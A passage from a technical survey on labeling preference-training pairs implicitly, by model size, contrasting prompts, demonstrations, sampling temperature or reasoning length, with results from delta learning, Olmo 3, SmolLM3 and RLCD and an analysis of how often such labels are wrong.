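The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Both runs used the same text, so the 1.1-point difference comes from the direction of the labels. The gain over the untrained model is less certain. Seven of the eight benchmarks went up, but about half of the net gain came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and there are no error margins.

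### The recipe with a 3B and a 1.5B model

For the main experiment, Geng and colleagues took over the preference stage of Tülu 3 and replaced its large models and its judge. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is Tülu 3 as it stood after imitation and before preference training. The procedure is short:

1. Take the prompts of the Tülu 3 preference data and drop about 6,000 duplicates, which leaves 264,806.
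2. Have Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct answer every prompt, and mark its answers as chosen.
3. Have Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, the next model down in the same family, answer every prompt, and mark its answers as rejected.
4. Train the student on all of this with DPO for one epoch.

The method uses no judge and no filters like ALMoST's. The DPO loss is a common variant that divides each response's change in log-probability by its length in tokens, so that long responses don't dominate. The developer still has to choose a learning rate and a value of β, and Geng and colleagues did so by trying several.

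They repeated the procedure with two other pairs of small models. The scores below are averages over eleven benchmarks, including the eight from the earlier tests.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
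| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | – | – | 63.0 |

All three pairs improved the student. Even the 1.5B model's answers helped as chosen responses, although that model scored 11.4 points below the student. The best pair improved the student as much as the original data did, even though GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses higher, at an average of 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98 for the 3B model's.

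For example, the student started at 76.0% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Geng and Lambert report that imitating Llama 3.2 3B lowered this to 70.3%, and imitating Llama 3.2 1B lowered it to 46.4%. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's raised it to 81.5%, above the 3B model's own 75.7%.

More than a third of the gain behind the 63.4 comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge and where the student's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The other ten benchmarks rose by about 4.4 points on average, which is still a large improvement. The small lead over the original Tülu 3 data also comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. The two datasets are practically tied over the other ten benchmarks, so it is fair to say that the two-model data matches the original, but not that it beats it.

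The chosen model, Qwen 2.5 3B, was no stronger than the student on average, but it was better at math. It scored 63.1 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while the student scored 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 could therefore come partly from copying a stronger model. Instruction following is a cleaner case because the 3B model scored 64.0 on IFEval, below the student's 71.3, and the student still improved to 78.6.

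The student's results also don't consistently follow the gaps between the two generators. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was worse than the 0.5B model at DROP, but the student trained on that pair still improved slightly, from 61.2 to 61.8. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the 1.5B model led by more than 22 points, but the student fell from 86.2 to 83.7. Choosing two generators by their scores on a particular skill therefore doesn't guarantee that the student will improve at it.

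Geng and colleagues read part of the best dataset to see what the student might be learning. They found no one way in which the 3B model's answers were always better. On mathematics and code, the 3B model was sometimes right where the 1.5B model was wrong, and on factual questions it sometimes gave more detail. On questions with short answers, it sometimes worked through the steps while the smaller model only stated a result.

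### The same pairs with a judge's labels

The comparison with Tülu 3 changes both the responses and the labels. To test the labels alone, Geng and colleagues kept the responses in their best dataset and had the GPT-4o judge from the Tülu 3 recipe relabel the pairs. This changed about one label in five. The student trained on the judge's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the student trained on the size rule's labels.

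This is the strongest result in favour of the rule, at least for this pair of models. Paying for a judge brought no improvement on average, though the results differed by benchmark. The student trained on the judge's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods (62.4 against 57.7), but lower on MATH (40.6 against 42.6) and AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues attribute the lower AlpacaEval 2 score to the judge's preference for long answers. The student trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

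The result doesn't establish that the size rule was right about the disputed pairs. GPT-4o could have been wrong about many of them, or the two answers in each pair could have been so close in quality that which one was preferred hardly affected training.

Two further checks suggest the recipe also works with a different student and a different loss. With OLMo-2-7B-SFT, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, as the student, the 3B-over-1.5B pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the judged data made for that model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached 62.4 when trained with SimPO, a preference loss that needs no frozen reference model. But Curci and colleagues later found that pairs from two fixed models did worse than judged data from a larger pool, and Geng and colleagues' own safety results were less encouraging than their results on the eleven benchmarks.

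### Olmo 3 Think

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the people behind delta learning work, soon used the recipe in a much bigger project, the family of open models described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both were trained on pairs in which the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B.

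For the Think model, the developers had already done a great deal of SFT, on about 2.3 million examples. They then found that more imitation had become harmful. These are averages over ten benchmarks for a development version with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same, after more SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses | 64.5 |
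| The same, after DPO on 32B over 0.6B | 72.9 |

Continued imitation of the 32B responses lowered the score on all ten benchmarks. DPO with the same responses as the chosen answers raised seven of the scores, including those on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition (58.8 to 66.3), and LiveCodeBench, a programming test (67.0 to 72.6). But the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2, a bigger drop than imitation caused.

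Unlike in the 3B-over-1.5B recipe, the larger model here, Qwen3 32B, was well ahead of the student. Copying its responses still lowered the student's score by almost six points. The developers conjecture that those responses were weaker than the data the student had already learned from. Training that also used the rejected responses raised the score by 2.6 points.

The gap between the generators is also far wider than in the earlier recipe. The developers wanted the rejected responses to be as bad as possible to make the contrast large. This fits a finding by Geng and colleagues that training generally works better with wider gaps, up to a point.

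The team also had a practical reason to use the size rule here. A judged pool in the style of UltraFeedback needs many different models, and few openly available models produced reasoning traces when it built its data. Two sizes of Qwen3 were enough for the size rule.

The final dataset has 200,000 prompts. The developers filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those in which the model identified itself as another company's product. Geng and Lambert list replies such as "My name is ChatGPT" among the problems they ran into. The developers left the rejected responses unfiltered because they thought a bad response might provide a useful contrast. The labels are still purely implicit, although software screened the chosen responses.

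After preference training, the developers used reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. In a test on the 7B model, SFT alone averaged 70.1, SFT followed by reinforcement learning 71.9, SFT followed by DPO 72.7, and all three stages together 74.1. The test was a single run with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but it suggests that the pairs still help when a more direct training signal is available.

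### Olmo 3 Instruct and the return of the judge

Many models can answer without a reasoning trace, so for Olmo 3 Instruct the developers could also use a judge. They first updated the UltraFeedback pipeline from their previous model, OLMo 2, with a better judge (GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o) and better generators, but this didn't help. They suspected that the new generators were all so capable that the best response to a prompt was hardly better than the others.

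They always included responses from weaker models in the set for each prompt. They also used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, whereas the older method could use any lower-scoring response. The averages below cover nine benchmarks.

| Preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Average |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
| Old OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and generators | 55.4 |
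| The same, with weak models included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Size rule only, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Size rule and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge did not improve the results until the developers deliberately brought bad responses back, by always including a weak model in the set and always using the worst response as the rejected one. With both changes, the judged pairs caught up with the size rule, which had reached 57.6 with two models and no judge. The changes also made the judged data more like data from the size rule, because the weak model's response is usually the one rejected. The judge can still reject a strong model's answer when it is the worst.

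The size rule did much better than the final judged pairs on MATH (79.1 against 72.6) but worse on IFEval (78.6 against 82.3), where it left the student below its starting score of 83.2. *Olmo 3* presents the 60.4 as evidence that the two signals complement each other. They probably do, but most of the mixture's advantage comes from BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, where it scored 66.9 against 49.5 for the size rule alone and 53.6 for the judged pairs. Without that benchmark, the mixture's lead over the size rule shrinks from 2.8 points to about 1.0.

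The finished dataset covers about 260,000 prompts. Ten thousand are multi-turn conversations in which the two responses differ only in the last turn. For these, the developers either applied the size rule to Qwen3 models again or took GPT-4o's reply as chosen and GPT-3.5's as rejected, much as Xu and colleagues had done two years earlier. For chat prompts, they also limited the difference in length between the two responses.

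Adding more pairs did not always help. In tests with pairs from the size rule, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then began to fall, while scores on AIME were still rising. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs as they would the learning rate. Lee and colleagues found something similar with reasoning data, where the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality trained a model about as well as the full set of 16,500. However, selecting those 5,000 requires scoring the responses, and the main advantage of the size rule is that it avoids this step.

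Geng and Lambert mention another complication of working at this scale. Of two SFT versions of a model, the one with the lower score sometimes scored much higher than the other after DPO. A team that picks its SFT version before starting on preference data can therefore pick the wrong one.

### SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes an open 3-billion-parameter model, released five months before Olmo 3, that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. For answers without reasoning, the developers used the Tülu 3 preference data, which a judge had labeled. No comparable dataset existed for answers with reasoning, so they generated their own pairs with the same two models Olmo 3 later used. They labeled the pairs by model size, with Qwen3 32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected.

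Qwen3 32B had also written some of the reasoning examples used in SmolLM3's SFT. As in Olmo 3 Think, the same strong model supplied examples for SFT and then the preferred answers for preference training. The developers trained on the pairs with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that they found more stable and that gave higher scores in their internal tests.

Hugging Face reports improvements in mathematics, science, coding, chat and other areas after this stage, but gives no separate figures for the pairs with reasoning and no comparison with judged pairs or further SFT. SmolLM3 shows that a second team found the size rule good enough to use in a released model, but the measurements of how much the rule helps come from Geng and colleagues and from Olmo 3.

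## Prompts, demonstrations and sampling settings as the label

When model size determines the label, two different models write each pair, so the responses differ in vocabulary, formatting and habits as well as quality. A developer can avoid much of this by having one model write both responses and changing only the setup, such as the prompt, the number of demonstrations, the temperature, or how long the model may reason before it answers. The developer then labels the response from the supposedly better setup as the chosen one.

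### An encouraging prompt and a discouraging one

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with prompts in *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation). They collected about 40,000 conversations that stop where an assistant should reply, and had a LLaMA model write two replies to each. They inserted a short description such as "(giving a helpful response)" before one reply and "(giving an unhelpful response)" before the other. They labeled the reply with the positive description as preferred and used the pairs to train a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning.

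The method should work because a model trained on a huge range of text can write both good and bad replies, and the description steers it toward one or the other. In one conversation, the user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. The encouraged reply begins "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons", and the discouraged one begins "By all means, please do". With no description, both of LLaMA 7B's replies went along with the user, so a judge had little basis for preferring either.

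Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with a standard judged method, in which the model writes two replies to the same plain prompt and then picks the better one. They also tried a hybrid that kept RLCD's replies but had the model judge which was better. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the chat model trained with RLCD. The chat model was always LLaMA 7B, and the sizes refer to the model that wrote and judged the pairs.

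| Task | Against judged pairs, 7B | Against judged pairs, 30B | Against relabeled RLCD pairs, 7B | Against relabeled RLCD pairs, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 35.9% | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the label, because the replies are the same on both sides. At 7 billion parameters, the prompt was a far better source of labels than the model's own judgment. At 30 billion, the two were close on harmlessness and helpfulness, and the model's judgment was better on outlines. Human raters rated RLCD more favorably at 30 billion, slightly preferring its outlines to those from judged pairs and scoring the two methods almost equal on helpfulness.

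The likely explanation is that a small model can follow a hint before it can reliably compare two texts. Current models are much better judges than LLaMA 30B, so these results only weakly support using prompt labels with them. Yang and colleagues suggest using gentler contrasts with larger models to produce pairs that are closer in quality, but they didn't test this.

RLCD's labels matched those of a reward model trained on human preferences for 68% of helpfulness pairs at 7 billion parameters and 74% at 30 billion, but for only 54% and 60% of harmlessness pairs. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, 54% agreement corresponds to a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations and 74% to about 0.9. The true gaps may be larger, since the reward model's mistakes also lower agreement.

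The contrast between the prompts mattered more than the encouragement. GPT-4 preferred RLCD on 89.9% of helpfulness questions when compared with a variant in which both replies came from the encouraging prompt and the model judged them. RLCD also beat SFT on 89.5% of questions when SFT used only the encouraged replies. This fits the later delta learning results, in which much of the benefit came from the rejected responses.

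### What the prompt leaves behind

Yang and colleagues tried to make the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the replies would differ in little besides the intended quality. The model still learned shortcuts. When the descriptions mentioned politeness, it quickly learned to raise its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many of those mentions. In a version that asked only for harmlessness, the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation.

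On helpfulness questions, the model trained on pairs from RLCD's 7-billion-parameter model also wrote longer answers, averaging 118 tokens compared with about 35 for the one trained on judged pairs. The longer answers may well have been more helpful, but GPT-4 may also have rewarded the length itself.

A prompt meant to improve responses can also fail to do so. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a case in which two responses to each prompt were sampled with an instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive, and two without it. The detailed responses were expected to be better. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the plain response on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, labeling the detailed response as preferred would have been wrong on 73% of pairs.

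The detailed prompt most hurt the completeness of the model's reasoning, lowering the average score from 3.0 to 1.7 out of 5. Earlier training had damaged the model's tendency to reason before answering, and the extra instruction may have made that worse. The developers chose their pairs by measured scores instead.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) keeps RLCD's contrasting prompts but adds a score from the model itself, on the grounds that sampling is random and models don't always follow instructions well. The score brings back some of the judging that the implicit label was meant to replace.

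*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used prompt labels to train a model to write rubrics. Qwen3 8B answered each question once with a rubric in its prompt and once without, and the answer written with the rubric counted as better. The model then learned to write rubrics that helped a small judge tell the two answers apart. With these rubrics, the judge's score on RewardBench 2 rose from 26.2% to 48.4%. Two other implicit labels did about as well. The score was 46.0% when answers from later in training counted as better, and 48.1% when an answer to the real question counted as better than an answer to a guessed version of it. Prompt labels can evidently teach something useful, but they had no clear advantage over the other implicit labels in this experiment.

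### More demonstrations

Demonstrations should help when a model wouldn't otherwise give the kind of answer the user wants. A base model, trained only to continue text, may not answer a question at all. ALMoST used base models, but its test showed little benefit from adding demonstrations.

Demonstrations help less when a model has already learned to follow instructions. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark that combines images and text, some base models gained more than ten points from demonstrations, while instruction-tuned models gained little and sometimes got worse. Choosing demonstrations that resembled the question worked no better than choosing them at random.

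The benefit of demonstrations also depends on the task. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports that demonstrations improved scores across 12 models by an average of 23.9 points on news text and 3.4 on legal text. Llama 3.3 70B got worse on both. Anyone who built preference pairs from that model by preferring the outputs prompted with demonstrations would have started from a false ranking.

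*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that demonstrations consistently lowered the performance of its model, which reasons at length. The paper recommends just describing the problem and the output format.

*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that even good demonstrations lowered accuracy for all five models tested. The demonstrations were worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and each test question was paired with those closest to it. On AIME 2025, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one demonstration and 4 to 8% with three.

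Wang and colleagues found that demonstrations closely resembling the test question could mislead the models. One test question asked about arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The demonstration used the same digits but split them into two groups that each sum to about 18. The model copied the sum of 18 without working through the conditions for divisibility. That sum is also correct for the test question, but the model left out the requirement that the last digit be even. In other cases, the model failed to apply a method that would have worked.

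The demonstrations did contain useful information. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher on AIME than with no demonstrations when it first extracted general advice from them and then solved the problem without seeing them. So even a good demonstration can produce a worse response if the model uses it badly, and a label based on the prompt would not reflect this.

Demonstrations can also help reasoning models. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% without demonstrations to a peak of 91.3% with 30. Examples probably help here because the boundary between neighbouring levels is a convention that the model can't work out by reasoning. A newer model, GPT-6.1-Terra, also benefited from demonstrations when it had to answer without reasoning. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit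 the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), it exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations on a task that involved tracking positions in a network.

Very large numbers of demonstrations can hurt performance even on ordinary tasks. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 400 demonstrations on standard mathematics benchmarks and up to 250 on GPQA. The model did worse than with a few, partly because it made more formatting errors.

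The quality of a demonstration is also hard to rank in advance. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions generally raised scores on MATH benchmark problems. For harder problems, its evaluation omitted demonstrations because they could limit how long the model reasoned. A developer who uses demonstrations as labels therefore needs to test the ranking first, on the same model and kind of task.

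### Lower temperature

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) should avoid unlikely slips that higher temperatures allow, and on some exact tasks it does. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 successfully converted nested expressions into another form and back 35.7% of the time at temperature zero, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0.

Models that reason at length, by contrast, often score higher with sampling than with greedy decoding. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 61.7% to 73.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and from 12.7% to 31.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Under greedy decoding, these models easily fall into repetition or reach the length limit before they answer.

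Pipis, Garg and colleagues studied this repetition in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses to AIME problems, and the 32-billion version looped in 37%.

The paper explains part of the problem with a simplified example. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training data continues with a useful next step 70% of the time and with a repeat of an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the useful step from four other possible steps, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Repetition, at 30%, is then the most probable option, so greedy decoding picks it every time the situation recurs. Sampling at temperature 1.0 picks it only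 30% of the time, so the model can escape the repetition.

Low-temperature looping was also more common on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small reasoning model, looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. If greedy responses were always marked as chosen, incorrect labels would therefore tend to cluster on the hardest problems, where developers most need correct labels.

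Temperature sometimes has only a small effect on accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested two models on 60 items each and found that accuracy at temperature 0.6 was within seven points of accuracy with greedy decoding. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did slightly better with sampling, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Without a test, it is therefore uncertain even which temperature's outputs should be labeled as better.

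*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found that repeated responses from one model become nearly identical below a certain temperature, which varies between models, and are then useless as preference pairs. Pairing greedy output with output sampled at a very high temperature would make the responses differ more, but training on those pairs would mostly raise the probability of words that were already likely. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect.

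### More room to reason

A model that writes out intermediate steps can split a problem into parts and check its work. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares judging with and without reasoning on the same items. In the reasoning category, both modes were right on 79.9% of items and both were wrong on 1.9%. Only the reasoning mode was right on 16.6%, and only the direct-answer mode was right on 1.7%.

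When only one answer was correct, it came from the reasoning mode about nine times in ten, a better record than that of any other setting in this section. But on 82% of the items, the two answers were equally right or wrong, so a label based on correctness would provide no training signal. On ordinary chat items, both modes were right 93.4% of the time.

The amount of reasoning is a less reliable guide than its presence. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, for different limits on the number of tokens:

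| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
| About 2,000 | 67.7% |
| About 4,000 | 72.3% |
| About 8,000 | 75.2% |
| About 16,000 | 76.0% |

A rule that more reasoning is better would wrongly rank a 1,024-token reasoning limit above no reasoning. The limit may have cut the model off before it finished. Above 1,024 tokens the rule ranks the limits correctly, but the last doubling adds less than a point.

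On some tasks, longer reasoning makes the answer worse even with an ample token budget. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built such tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the prompt says that the user has an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% as it reasoned for longer and kept returning to the irrelevant numbers.

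Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length either by asking for more or less reasoning, or by sampling five responses without mentioning length and sorting them from shortest to longest. In the sorted responses, with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest to 30% on the longest, but it didn't show this pattern when they set the amount of reasoning. Long responses may partly be a sign that the model was already confused, so a label based on the amount of reasoning allowed is safer than one based on the amount used.

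These tasks are unusual, and Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks and little on older tasks known to be difficult for larger models. The size rule and a rule based on reasoning thus seem to fail on different questions. Pairs that combine the two might be more reliable than pairs based on either alone, though they would also contain two sources of style differences.

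### What holding the model fixed changes

Curci and colleagues derived a formula for how well a spurious feature predicts the label when the same two generators write every pair:

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p(chosen) − p(rejected)|

Here p is the share of each generator's responses that have the feature. The derivation assumes only that the two responses are sampled independently, so it also applies to one model with two prompts. If the prompt doesn't affect the feature, as with a phrase the model often uses, both shares are the same and the accuracy is 50%. This is the main advantage of using one model. Classifiers that recognise a system by its writing, as in *Style over Substance*, would lose many of the clues they rely on.

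The setup can still introduce clues unrelated to quality, and when the quality gap is small, even weak clues can predict the label as well as quality does. RLCD's harmlessness labels at 7 billion parameters matched real quality on 54% of pairs. Any feature whose frequency differs by eight percentage points between the two prompts would predict those labels equally well, and the frequency of an apology at the start of a reply could easily differ by that much. For the best two-model dataset of Geng and colleagues, with 80.5% agreement, the difference would have to be 61 points. The comparison is rough because the two agreement figures come from different checks, but it shows how a pair from one model can have fewer stylistic differences and still be more vulnerable to those that remain.

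## Better on average, worse on a given prompt

A generator that is better on average still gives the worse answer on some prompts, and the rule marks that answer as chosen anyway. For the size rule, measured label agreement (the share of labels that an outside check confirms) ranges from 66% to 89%, and simple arithmetic explains most of that spread.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. The stronger generator is right 80% of the time and the weaker one 60%, and their results are independent.

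| Stronger generator | Weaker generator | Share of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | Reversed |
| Right | Right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | Tie |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | Tie |

The two answers tie on 56% of pairs. The label is correct on 32% of all pairs, which is 73% of the 44% that differ. If ties count as half correct, as in the test for spurious features by Curci and colleagues, the label's accuracy falls to 60% (32% plus half of 56%).

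Ties add equally to both generators' accuracy, so the gap in accuracy is just the share of correct labels minus the share of reversed ones. If S is the share of pairs that differ (the separable pairs) and a is the agreement among them, then:

gap = S × a − S × (1 − a) = S × (2a − 1)

In the example, 0.44 × (2 × 0.727 − 1) gives the expected 0.20. The equation holds even if the two generators aren't independent, so it also works on real data.

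Many responses aren't simply right or wrong, so the other simple model is the earlier bell curve, with the same spread s for both generators. When two independent quantities are subtracted, their variances add, so the difference in quality has a standard deviation of s√2. The weaker response wins with probability

Φ( −gap / (s√2) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A gap of one s gives Φ(−0.71), or 24%. Exact ties disappear in this model, but near-ties take their place. With a gap of one s, about two in five of the wrong labels are on pairs whose answers are less than half a standard deviation apart, so many of the mistakes are small ones.

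### Easy and hard prompts

With real models, a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so their results aren't independent. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with accuracies of 95% and 85%, and half are hard, with accuracies of 65% and 35%. The averages are still 80% and 60%, but correct labels fall from 32% of pairs to 28%, reversed labels fall from 12% to 8%, and agreement among separable pairs rises from 73% to 77%.

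Shared difficulty removes the same amount from the correct and reversed labels, since the gap between them has to stay at 20 points. In the extreme case, where the weaker model solves only prompts that the stronger one also solves, 20% of labels are correct, none are reversed, and 80% of pairs are ties. If the two models have different specialties, both correct and reversed labels become more common, because each model succeeds where the other fails.

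The bell-curve model changes in a similar way. Difficulty that affects both answers equally cancels out of the difference in quality. If it accounts for half of the variance in quality, the difference has a standard deviation of s instead of s√2. With a gap of one s in average quality, the response from the weaker setup is then better 16% of the time instead of 24%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured this effect by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. If two models both have accuracy p and are independent, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2p(1 − p). On most benchmarks, Wang found roughly half of that, p(1 − p). For models of similar accuracy, this variance is almost the same as the separable share. Two models that are both right about 70% of the time would therefore differ on about 21% of questions, compared with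 42% if they were independent.

A model's success rate on a single question tends to be close to either zero or 100%. Two models of similar strength therefore usually both succeed or both fail, so a dataset built from their answers contains many ties.

### Lucky samples and stable reversals

A weaker model can win on a prompt through luck, or because it is reliably better at that prompt. Telling the two apart takes many attempts at the same prompt.

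Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, did this with BERT, an early family of language models, which they used mainly to classify whether one sentence follows from another. BERT-Large beat the smaller BERT-Base on 7% of items and lost to it on 4.5%, so the size rule would have been right on about 61% of the items where one beat the other. But two copies of BERT-Base with different random seeds in their final training also disagreed on about 8% of items, despite almost identical overall accuracy, so many of BERT-Large's losses could have been due to chance.

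The researchers trained 50 copies of each model size and compared their success rates on each item. After allowing for chance, BERT-Large was worse than BERT-Mini, the smallest model, on at least 4% of items, even though it was 10 points more accurate overall. Some of those items had doubtful or wrong answer keys, but others were sound.

In preference data, the luck comes mainly from sampling. Wang separated sampling luck from stable differences between models on MATH500, a set of competition problems, using about 1,000 answers per question from each model. Stable differences typically made up less than a fifth of the variance in the gap between two models' scores, and sampling accounted for the rest. On problems like these, most reversed labels probably come from lucky samples, and drawing both answers again could well correct the order.

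Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily help. On CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a short program does, the total variance was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from stable differences at 0.2 and from sampling luck at 0.8. If the gap between the models also stays the same, a developer who lowers the temperature will get about as many reversed labels as before, but on the same prompts every time. That could make training worse, since errors that follow a pattern don't tend to cancel out the way random ones do.

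### Checking the labels with a judge

Geng and colleagues found that the labels for their 3B-over-1.5B pairs matched GPT-4o's 80.5% of the time, which leaves about 52,000 labels that GPT-4o would reverse. In the bell-curve model, 80.5% corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

They cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. By comparison, 80.5% looks good, but it is also puzzling. If a judge were right 65% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to model size, even a perfect rule would agree with it on only 65% of pairs.

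This has several possible explanations. GPT-4o is a later model than the one in that estimate, and the pairs it judged may have been easier. The human labels may be unreliable, as they were in the study where people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. The judge and the size rule may also share a bias, for example if the judge favors long, tidy answers and the larger model writes more of them.

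These explanations have opposite implications for the size rule's accuracy. If GPT-4o were right on 90% of pairs and its errors were unrelated to model size, 80.5% agreement would put the rule's accuracy at about 88%. Shared errors instead inflate agreement, because a pair that both get wrong counts as agreement. The 80.5% figure doesn't show which effect is larger.

A larger judge model may not be much better at identifying which response people prefer. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes small models trained to predict which of two responses people preferred. Averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization data, a 0.5-billion-parameter model matched 62.5% of the human labels, and one 14 times its size matched 65.7%. The paper's explanation is that choosing between two responses is a fairly simple task. Noisy human labels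 and near-ties would also produce a small gain like this.

Judges also predict too few ties. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, people rated most pairs as equal on safety and truthfulness, while judges predicted ties far less often. Only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the 66.0% accuracy of always guessing the most common human label. When a judge picks a winner between two answers that people consider equal, its agreement with the size rule is weak evidence that the rule found the better answer.

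### Checking the labels against correct answers

Sun and colleagues checked final answers against known solutions instead of using judges. They tested seven pairs of models, each pair from the same family, on reasoning questions from GSM8K and search questions that required looking up several facts in Wikipedia. The last column of the table shows how much the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3 8B, rose after training on each set of pairs.

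| Chosen over rejected | Task | Gap in accuracy (points) | Separable pairs | Agreement on those | Student's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | Search | 16.28 | 21.3% | 88.2% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | Search | 14.97 | 19.2% | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| AceSearcher 7B over 3B | Search | 14.35 | 20.8% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Search | 13.76 | 17.6% | 89.1% | 0.2 |
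| DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B | Reasoning | 7.68 | 23.6% | 66.3% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | Reasoning | 6.83 | 20.3% | 66.8% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Reasoning | 6.27 | 18.8% | 66.7% | 0.8 |

The two Qwen3 rows show that the size rule's error rate depends on the task. The 7,473 math questions gave about 1,520 pairs that could be separated using the answer key, and the rule was right on about 1,010 of them and wrong on about 500. The 7,638 search pairs included about 1,470 separable ones, and the rule was wrong on only about 160. Among separable pairs, the same two models under the same rule produced wrong labels three times as often on math as on search. For each task, about 6,000 labels could not be checked against the answer key.

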